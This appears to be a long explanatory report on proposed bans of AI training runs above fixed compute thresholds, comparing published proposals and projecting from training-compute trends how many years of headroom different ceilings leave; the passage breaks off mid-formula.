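# High ceilings on AI training compute: limits set above today's largest models

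## What a ceiling above the frontier is, and what is claimed for it

A ceiling on AI training compute is a rule against training any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Some proposals set that amount below what companies already use, so developers would have to stop part of their current work. A high ceiling is set above the frontier, the largest training runs so far, so companies could keep training models of today's size and somewhat larger ones. Supporters expect governments to accept such a rule sooner than a freeze, and they want to develop ways to check compliance before anyone reaches the limit. Critics reply that banning what nobody yet does is merely symbolic, or that the limit will start to matter only after someone has built a dangerous system.

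### Counting a training run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In a training run, computers expose the model to data and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Developers usually train a model in stages. Pre-training on a broad range of text and other data gives the model its general abilities. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning on narrower examples and reinforcement learning, then prepares it for use.

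A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of compute used to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would be the car's speed. The totals are so large that people usually write them as powers of ten, and 10^27 is ten times 10^26.

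Four quantities give the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of the run waiting for memory or for one another. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models, and its methods page, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. The page works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer reported about 2,500 V100-days, which is the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilisation of 0.3:

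2,500 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would be more than 100,000 times that. Chips are now usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which runs at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, and analysts express the capacity of mixed clusters in H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, and 400,000 would need about 72. A limit in FLOP applies equally to both runs, so an inspector who has counted the chips in a building still has to find out how long they ran and what they were computing.

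Developers can also work out the total from the design of the model. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token (a word or a piece of one), and about four more to calculate the correction. The total is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Since a developer chooses both numbers before starting, it knows in advance whether a run will exceed a limit.

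Outsiders know much less. Epoch AI gives its best-documented estimates a 90 per cent range of a factor of three either way, and its speculative estimates, including the one for GPT-4, a factor of about 31. Headroom is the ratio between a ceiling and the largest existing run, so if the size of that run is uncertain by a factor of three, the headroom is too.

Proposals also differ on which operations to count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning at that time usually added around 1 per cent to the total. A recital of the European Union's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes the broadest rule in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which adds a large model's compute to the total for any small model that learns from its outputs.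 The same run can therefore fall under a ceiling by Heim and Koessler's rule and over it by Aguirre's, and this will happen more often as developers move more work out of pre-training.

### Why limit compute at all

Regulators target compute because it is easier to control than any other input to a model. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the main reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to restrict. Inspectors can also count the chips and measure how much they are used.

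The chips also come from very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC currently makes almost all advanced logic chips and that ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory.

A prohibition must also be based on a quantity that people can know before training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would ideally limit capabilities directly. But according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then containing it may be impossible.

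The argument is weakest where it connects compute to danger. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, regularly enough that researchers describe the relationship with scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, but unevenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that during the development of GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Greater capability in turn tends to mean greater risk, though much depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. None of these links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

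Specialised models can stay below the ceiling. AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of proteins better than any human can, and Heim and colleagues estimate that its training took fewer than 10^23 operations. A dangerous biological model trained with that much compute would be far below a high ceiling.

As methods improve, developers also get more capability out of the same number of FLOP. Researchers call the capability gained per unit of compute algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year gives effective compute. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw FLOP, but much harder to measure.

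Governments or companies could also limit AI development using measures other than compute. Since the summer of 2026, people in the field have used the word "pacing" for deliberately choosing how fast frontier capability advances. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists things a government could limit for that purpose, including measured capability, assessed risk, and the share of a company's chips that may be used for research. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, so comparing their scores per token without adjustment is misleading. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training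 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as one component of a wider regime but warn that developers could game the measure.

### Where the line sits and what happens there

A limit below the frontier restricts the training of models of a kind people already use. MIRI's proposal, for example, would forbid new runs above 10^24 FLOP but let people keep using the larger models that exist. A limit at the frontier stops runs from growing beyond the size of today's largest. Only a limit above the frontier leaves headroom for larger runs, which can also be measured as the time until runs reach the ceiling.

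A fixed ceiling set above the frontier stops no one until the largest training runs reach it, which they will if they keep growing. When President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold at 10^26 FLOP, no known model had reached it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first to do so, and projects that around 30 models will have reached it by the start of 2027.

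The executive order required developers above 10^26 FLOP to notify the government, report how they protected the model and share the results of their safety tests, but it did not ban training. The EU's AI Act attaches heavier duties at 10^25 FLOP and allows a developer to show that its model poses no systemic risk. These are reporting thresholds, which trigger duties such as disclosure but leave the training run lawful, whereas a prohibition makes the run unlawful. A plan can include both a reporting threshold and a prohibition. For example, Aguirre's plan in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* requires developers to report models above 10^25 FLOP and bans any above 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any system had used when he wrote in 2025.

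Bans set above today's largest models are unusual. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that the international ones generally set lower thresholds than domestic laws do. Most of those thresholds trigger oversight, and some proposals add a higher threshold above which nobody may build a model.

Much of the research in favour of compute thresholds is about reporting, and applying it to bans takes some care. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and advises regulators not to base high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer does some paperwork and a later test can correct the mistake, but a ban would leave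 no model to test. Heim and Koessler also hold that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, and no requirement is stricter than a ban. Their reasoning is a problem for any ban based on compute alone, though less of one if the threshold is high.

### Four claims and what would test them

Supporters and critics of high ceilings each make two claims, all of which depend on headroom, the gap between the ceiling and the compute used to train today's largest models. With more headroom, signatories give up less by signing, but the rule takes longer to have any effect. Evidence for one of the supporters' claims may therefore also support one of the critics' claims.

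The first claim is that a high ceiling is easier to agree on. A limit at or below the frontier takes something away from whoever is ahead, while a high one restricts only future plans. Evidence for the claim would include negotiators signing a cap with room under it after refusing a freeze, in AI or in earlier arms control, or companies backing a distant limit while opposing a near one. Evidence against it would be the parties fighting just as hard over the high number. They might well do so if each wants to be in the lead in three years' time, or if investors have already paid for data centres that are worth building only for training runs above the limit.

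Supporters also say that a high ceiling gives time to build verification, meaning the equipment and institutions that let each side check the other's compliance. A high ceiling should also make checking easier. MIRI, which prefers a low limit, acknowledges that a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise find that hidden facilities become harder to detect as the threshold falls.

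The claim fails if engineers need longer to get verification working than frontier runs take to reach the ceiling. It also fails if governments sign an agreement but never build the verification, and the history of other treaties offers evidence on how likely that is. A less obvious drawback is compute overhang, the stock of unused capacity that builds up under a limit. AI Futures Project warns that idle chips could produce a very fast jump in capability once an international agreement dissolves. The time gained would then be worth less than it looked.

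Critics call a high ceiling symbolic because it forbids nothing that anyone is doing. This is true by definition on the day it is signed, so the useful evidence is about whether the ceiling would later stop anyone from doing what they otherwise would. The criticism is weak if companies have already ordered chips, power and buildings for training runs above the limit, because the ceiling would then constrain them from a known date. It is stronger if nobody intends to train models that large, or if governments tend to raise or drop fixed limits once activity comes close to them.

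The remaining objection is that developers will reach dangerous capabilities with less compute than the ceiling allows. Some advocates of limits concede much of this. Aguirre writes in Keep the Future Human that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerously powerful general AI "unless it is quite low", and he relies on his cap mainly to stop a runaway to superintelligence. MIRI says nobody knows how high is too high.

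Researchers can still narrow the question by estimating how quickly algorithmic efficiency rises and how much post-training improves a model of fixed size. Fast gains at constant compute would support the critics. If the gains depended on ever larger runs, a ceiling would slow them too, and the objection would be much weaker. The strongest evidence against a ceiling would be a model trained with far less compute than the proposed limit that can already do what the ceiling is meant to prevent.

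## Published proposals and where they set the number

Few of the people who want to ban very large training runs have said how large a run should be before it is banned. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found a prohibition threshold in only four. Chapter 8 of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues set the threshold at 10^25 and MIRI set it at 10^24, both well below the frontier. The other four proposals concern verification and don't specify a threshold.

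### Aguirre's two limits

Aguirre wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. He proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on total computation and another of 10^20 FLOP/s on how fast a model runs. The first limit was higher than any training run at the time. In a note to it, he says a higher or lower limit might prove justified as people learn how capability grows with compute. He offers no calculation that ties 10^27 to a particular level of danger.

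Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, addresses a risk that a training ceiling does not. He thinks that many copies of a highly capable model, running fast and sharing what they learn, would probably amount to a superintelligence even if no single model had grown.

Keep the Future Human describes its total limit in two ways. In the main chapter, the limit applies to all the compute that goes into any output of a model, including the compute spent running it. In the appendixes, it applies to training alone. The difference could matter for AI agents that work for months and build on their own earlier output. Under the broader wording, a system running at the maximum permitted speed could use up the whole allowance of 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, without any further training.

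An auditor would count the compute by starting from a model's output and tracing back every computation that could have changed it, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If another AI model generated some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the material. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses its outputs to train a second model with 5 × 10^26. Neither run exceeds the limit, but the second model's total is 1.1 × 10^27, so it would be illegal. If each generation of models learns from the outputs of the last, the totals accumulate, leaving less compute for each new model under the same limit. Aguirre exempts trial models that people examine and discard, so a developer could make several runs just under the limit and keep the best.

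In the scenario he describes, the US government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. American officials would urge other countries to follow and warn them that the pause might end if they refused.

Within about a year, companies would have to register all runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers would have to equip their chips so that any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s (roughly 1,000 H100s) needed regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor, by default the company that sells the chips, would receive data on how the cluster was used and report the totals to a US agency, which could compare them with the register.

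Next, the United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would restrict exports of high-end chips to non-members. The agency and its member states would agree on legally binding limits only in the last step, when the chips would already be reporting to the agency directly. So 10^27 is a starting figure, and states would settle the treaty number after building the means to check it. This order fits the supporters' claim that a high ceiling gives time for verification. The first stage would also depend on goodwill. In an earlier draft, Aguirre accepted that the American pause might have no clear enforcement mechanism, but he expected most companies to comply anyway.

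After that the agency could lower the limit "to compensate for better algorithms etc." It could also raise the limit if it judged this safe, and Aguirre suggests provable guarantees of safety as the standard. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for a large model, so under that standard the limit could for now only be lowered. He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that if the most capable AI systems followed the same trend, a compute limit would not be useful for very long.

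Aguirre has raised his proposed limit as frontier models have grown. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) wanted to stop at about the level of GPT-4, which he put at roughly 10^25 FLOP. He thought this level might be the boundary between AI that competes with humans and AI that surpasses them. His revised draft of September 2024 used 10^26 FLOP in its worked example, and the 2025 version used 10^27.

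The speed limit rose even more, from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The older figure was near the top of his estimated range for the computing speed a GPT-4-class model needs to process text as fast as a person. Part of the increase comes from a change of definition, because the 2024 limit applied to a single neural network, while the 2025 measure is approximately the speed of the whole cluster running the model.

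In the 2024 draft, Aguirre argued for stopping near the current level because nobody knows when loss of control becomes unstoppable. He wrote that it might happen with the next generation of models or the one after. That argument supports stopping early but not choosing 10^27 over 10^26. The most likely explanation for the increase is that companies had by then trained models above the old figure or were about to.

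### Miotti's limit moves above the frontier

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) recommended a global ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, which Miotti described as around the size of ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, already in use by then, had taken twenty times as much compute to train. Miotti pointed out that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, that leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI within a few years, and that new techniques kept making models more powerful for the same compute. The only exemption was for MAGIC, a proposed multinational consortium that would continue advanced research in secure facilities.

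*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a draft treaty under which states would prohibit the development, deployment, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Taken literally, the draft would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. States would also ban human-level AI, however little compute it needed.

The draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, whereas Aguirre's essay uses 16-bit operations as its standard. Chips perform 16-bit operations faster, but with less precise numbers. Two agreements that set the same numerical limit might therefore allow different training runs unless negotiators also agreed on a conversion.

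Miotti expected the threshold to fall, and the draft treaty recognises that dangerous AI will need less compute over time. The parties would review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year, and a future agency would take over adjusting it. The agency could lift the ban only with compelling evidence that it could build human-level and superintelligent AI safely.

By the April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Miotti and his co-authors had raised the ban threshold to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold increase in eighteen months. The largest known training runs grew about 25-fold over the same period. The plan also limits computing speed to 10^19 FLOP/s and requires licences from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s.

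*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, where Miotti works, describes the licences. A developer would submit plans for managing risk, including shutdown procedures, before training above 10^25 FLOP. Data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s would track their hardware and identify their customers. A regulator could also prohibit, at any level of compute, superintelligent systems, systems able to escape their designated environment and AI that improves other AI. ControlAI gives no FLOP figure for a ban and leaves the thresholds to a safety board. Regulation would thus rely mainly on licences and bans on particular capabilities, with 10^27 FLOP as an outer limit.

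The proposal's first set of measures is intended, if properly carried out, to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. No fixed compute ceiling could do that on its own. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that continued for twenty years, a run of 10^27 FLOP would achieve what now takes about 3.5 billion times as much compute.

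The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* may matter more than the training ceiling. The limit of 10^19 FLOP/s corresponds to about 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, these would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year and take nearly eight years to reach 10^27. If the limit applies to whole data centres, as ControlAI's licence for computing facilities does, a developer using a single site could not repeat the largest runs of 2025.

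### How much room the numbers left

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For earlier proposals, the table compares the limit with GPT-4, which Aguirre used as his reference point.

| Proposal | Date | Ban on training above | Run for comparison | Limit divided by run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, treaty draft | 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.05 |
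| Aguirre, revised draft | September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 |
| Keep the Future Human | 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 |
| *A Narrow Path* | April 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.02 |
| MIRI | November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.002 |

The two best-known high ceilings were set at 10^27 FLOP, about twice the compute used to train the largest model in 2025. The margin was small because advocates choose round powers of ten, and the next one up happened to be close. A limit of 10^28 FLOP would have been about twenty times the largest model's compute.

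Even the doubling is uncertain, because the margin of error in Epoch AI's best estimates means the largest run may have used anything from 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At the low end, developers had sixfold headroom under the new ceilings, while at the high end the run had already exceeded them. The estimate for GPT-4 is even less certain, so the fivefold headroom in Aguirre's 2024 draft is unreliable. His counting rule would also reduce the headroom, because it includes compute that the usual estimates omit.

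These ceilings are hard to dismiss as symbolic because they leave so little room. A company that wanted its next model to use three times as much compute would have run into the limit at once. But the supporters' other claim, that a high ceiling gives engineers time to build verification, is weaker here, because one more doubling may not give them much time.

### Why MIRI rejects a high limit

MIRI proposes a limit a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, though neither knows at what level AI becomes dangerous. MIRI's researchers want the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. They hope the dangerous level is above today's best models, but they do not know how far above.

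MIRI argues that scaling laws do not settle the question, because a forecaster would still have to connect a model's loss to real-world abilities such as doing AI research. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance and concludes that the driver should brake.

The researchers also think current models may be close to some of the abilities they fear. AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI has announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI is particularly worried about automated AI research because its spread would make restrictions on research harder to verify.

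Delay is another reason to set the initial limit low. MIRI expects an agreement to take effect one or two years after its proposal. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 10^24 FLOP will by then achieve what takes three to nine times as much compute today. MIRI's researchers believe recent progress has been faster than that.

One objection is that companies have already trained far larger models without causing a catastrophe, so a limit at the level of those models seems no more dangerous than the present. MIRI's point about algorithms is a partial answer, because a new run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with next year's methods would produce a more capable model than those already trained. The answer is weaker if an agreement also stops the methods from improving, as MIRI proposes.

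*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits research advancing towards superintelligence or undermining verification. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, monitors would check that developers used only algorithms that existed before the agreement. Aguirre's 2024 draft, by contrast, would let research continue unimpeded. A high ceiling without limits on research becomes less effective as methods improve. MIRI's low ceiling should lose effectiveness more slowly, provided the coalition can enforce the research ban.

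The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for a halt, would close another gap by banning any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Without that rule, a developer could take an existing model, whose original training the treaty does not restrict, and make it much more capable with a run below 10^24. The executive council of the treaty's agency could permit larger runs by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

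Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a low limit the world would give up useful AI, industry and investors would lose money, and the United States would lose its lead. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so many more organisations can afford one, and inspectors would have more runs to watch than under a higher limit. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, would have to be kept in monitored facilities, and MIRI concedes that clusters as small as 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

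MIRI calls its 10^24 FLOP limit a gamble that this is too little compute to train a superintelligence with the algorithms available when the agreement begins. A reader suggested that political feasibility rather than safety analysis had determined the higher thresholds in existing laws. MIRI's author agreed and said that the post concentrated on safety. Political feasibility may also have determined the two ceilings at 10^27 FLOP, neither of which comes with a published analysis showing that models just below it would be safe.

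Al Ramiah and colleagues fall between the two camps. Their ban begins at 10^25 FLOP, where Aguirre would require only registration and Miotti only a licence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the proposal also includes limits on chip production and on-chip software that stops the chips from working without a valid licence.

### Ceilings that move

All these plans let somebody change the number, but none gives a schedule or formula for doing so. Aguirre gives the power to an agency in discussion with member states, Miotti to a yearly conference and later an agency, ControlAI to its safety board, and MIRI to the treaty's technical secretariat. The history of other fixed limits may help show whether officials would use such powers.

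If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the limit must be cut to a third each year to hold effective compute constant. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would fall below the largest runs of 2025 in less than eight months and reach 3.3 × 10^26 after twelve. If companies trained larger models in the meantime, the ceiling would fall below the largest run even sooner. Under Aguirre's clause, there is thus a choice between keeping the ceiling above the largest models and preserving its effect on capability.

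Governments could instead let the limit rise at a fixed rate. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would multiply the permitted size by about 1.58 annually. The limit would double every eighteen months and grow tenfold in five years. By Aguirre's account, the largest training runs grew by a factor of 100 million in the ten years to 2023, or 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, which is four times the target rate.

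Like a high ceiling, a rising limit allows larger models, but it sets no final maximum. If it started at the size of today's largest models, it would restrict companies immediately, because they would want to grow faster than it allowed. Governments would then have no time to build verification before the limit began to restrict companies. Better algorithms would add to the permitted growth. If they tripled efficiency each year, effective compute could still rise almost fivefold a year.

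### Limits on chip shares and perplexity

AI Futures Project's idea is to cap the share of a company's chips that may go to research, rather than the compute used in a training run. A company that owned 500,000 H100s and could use a fifth of them for research would have 100,000 for experiments and training and would keep the rest for serving customers. Those 100,000 chips could still complete a run of 10^27 FLOP within a year. A share limit sets no maximum size for a model, because a company that doubled its stock of chips would double its research capacity too.

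A share limit has the advantage of restricting the experiments through which developers find better algorithms, which a ceiling on single runs does not restrict. Like a high ceiling, it leaves existing products on the market. Unlike a high ceiling, it would take effect immediately for any company that now uses a larger share for research, since that company would have to cut back. Inspectors would need to distinguish research from ordinary use. The monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose starts with a similar task, determining whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first.

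OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would limit what models can do. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, suggested that AI developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would be set in advance, but instead of being banned from passing them, a developer could pass each one by showing adequate safeguards. The parties to the agreement would be companies.

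Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity, so the rule would set a minimum. Unlike a limit in FLOP, this minimum would account for better algorithms automatically, because it would apply however much compute a model used to reach it.

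But a developer cannot be sure of a model's perplexity before training it, although it can measure perplexity during the run and stop. An inspector can learn little about perplexity by counting chips and hours. The rule therefore lacks two of the main advantages of regulating compute, which developers can estimate in advance and inspectors can check.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to make developers use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Aguirre's counting rule would at least include the compute used for that training.

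## Trend projections: how many years of room a ceiling leaves

A ceiling's figure in FLOP does not reveal when it will begin to stop anyone. The date also depends on the size of the largest existing run and on how fast such runs grow. If the largest run grows by the same factor every year, then

years of headroom = ln(ceiling / largest run) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A ceiling at 25 times the largest run lasts two years if runs grow fivefold a year, because 5 × 5 = 25. Raising any ceiling tenfold adds about 1.4 years at that rate, however high it was before.

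### The largest known run

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold). Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives fivefold annual growth, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

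OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which probably took more compute to train. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian edition of a New York Times article, puts its training at almost 10^27 operations. That is more than fifty million times the 1.8 × 10^19 of GPT-1, so the estimate lies between 9 × 10^26 and 10^27. Bhatia warns that such figures are estimates because large companies do not give details of how they train their systems.

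Public statements about the hardware allow a rough check of Bhatia's figure of 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Greg Brockman called Astra OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The GPUs were Nvidia Blackwells, which each reach about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 10^20 operations a second and need 104 days to reach Bhatia's figure. An unofficial tracking page, *GPT 6*, lists pre-training as running from about January to July 2026. Six months of continuous training would total 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, so Bhatia's figure is plausible but may be too low.

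### Headroom under three ceilings

The table applies the formula to both starting points, taking Astra at 9 × 10^26 FLOP. It counts the years from each model's release.

| Starting run | Ceiling | Growth 4× a year | Growth 5× a year | Growth 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 10^27 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 10^28 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 10^29 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
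| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10^27 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10^28 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10^29 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The limit of 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre and Miotti proposed is no longer a high ceiling. The trend projected from Astra reaches it in less than a month, and that date has already passed. A government that adopted the limit today would freeze training runs at about their present size, and could expect the resistance that a freeze provokes. Supporters of a ceiling who want to leave room for growth now have to argue for 10^28 FLOP or more.

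At fivefold growth a year from Astra, a developer would release a model of 10^28 FLOP around March 2028 and one of 10^29 around August 2029. Starting from Grok 4 instead moves the 10^28 date about ten months earlier, to May 2027. As a small test of the method, fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of 10^27 FLOP by December 2025, but Astra only came close to that size nine months later.

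A ceiling affects developers before any model reaches it, because they decide the size of a training run when it starts. If a run takes about eight months, the company planning a 10^28 model for March 2028 would have to change its plans by the summer of 2027. This earlier date is the more relevant deadline for anyone hoping to use the headroom to build verification.

### How far off the starting point could be

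When developers have disclosed too little for the usual calculations, Epoch AI has estimated a language model's training compute from what models with similar benchmark scores normally need. This method becomes less reliable when developers find ways to get the same scores with less compute, because it may then overestimate the size of the training run.

At a given growth rate, a threefold error shifts every result by the same number of years, ln 3 divided by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. The shift is 0.8 years at fourfold growth, 0.7 at fivefold and 0.6 at sixfold. The table shows the effect at fivefold growth, counting from September 2026.

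| Ceiling | Largest run was really 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 0.7 years | 0.1 years | already exceeded |
| 10^28 | 2.2 years | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 10^29 | 3.6 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |

For a ceiling close to the frontier, uncertainty about the size of the largest run matters more than the growth rate. A ceiling of 10^27 could be above or below the compute used to train today's largest model. At 10^29, the same uncertainty shifts the projected date by eight months either way, but the ceiling is at least two years off under any plausible estimate of the largest run.

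Epoch AI's speculative estimates can be off by a factor of 31, which would shift the projected number of years under a ceiling by 2.1 in either direction. For Astra, the hardware rules out errors that large. A compute total 31 times lower would have taken 100,000 Blackwell chips three or four days, and one 31 times higher would have taken them almost nine years. A single public remark about the number of chips therefore narrows the range considerably, and a treaty requiring developers to report their chips and running time would narrow it further.

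### Why growth may slow

The largest runs have lately grown more slowly than the trend of fivefold a year. By Bhatia's figures, the compute behind OpenAI's GPT models rose about nineteenfold a year from GPT-1 in June 2018 to GPT-4 in March 2023, and about threefold a year from GPT-4 to Astra. Some of the early growth was catching up, since GPT-1 was small even for its time. But the record for training compute across all companies has also grown more slowly. It rose 1.8-fold in the fourteen months from Grok 4 to Astra, or about 1.7-fold a year. Astra would have used 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP if the record had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4.

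Two uncertain estimates cannot establish a new rate, and 2025 was an unusual year. GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, disappointed people. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop in the series. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new post-training methods that could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of post-training matches what previously took $200 million of pre-training.

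OpenAI had neither the time nor the data to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the saving in compute to be temporary, because developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up much of the total. After that, they could keep up the pace only by enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5, and the estimates for Astra support this forecast.

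Splitting the trend into parts helps show what could slow it for longer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest run by multiplying the money invested in its hardware, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. Investment has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that computing speed per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year and run length 1.4-fold. Multiplying the three rates gives growth of about 5.7-fold a year, near the top of the range for the overall trend.

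#### The longest useful run

Run length is the part most likely to stop growing. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for a long time, or wait and begin with better chips and methods. Suppose that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, and that a run keeps whatever it started with. The effective compute of a run lasting T years is then proportional to

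T × (3 × 1.35)^(−T)

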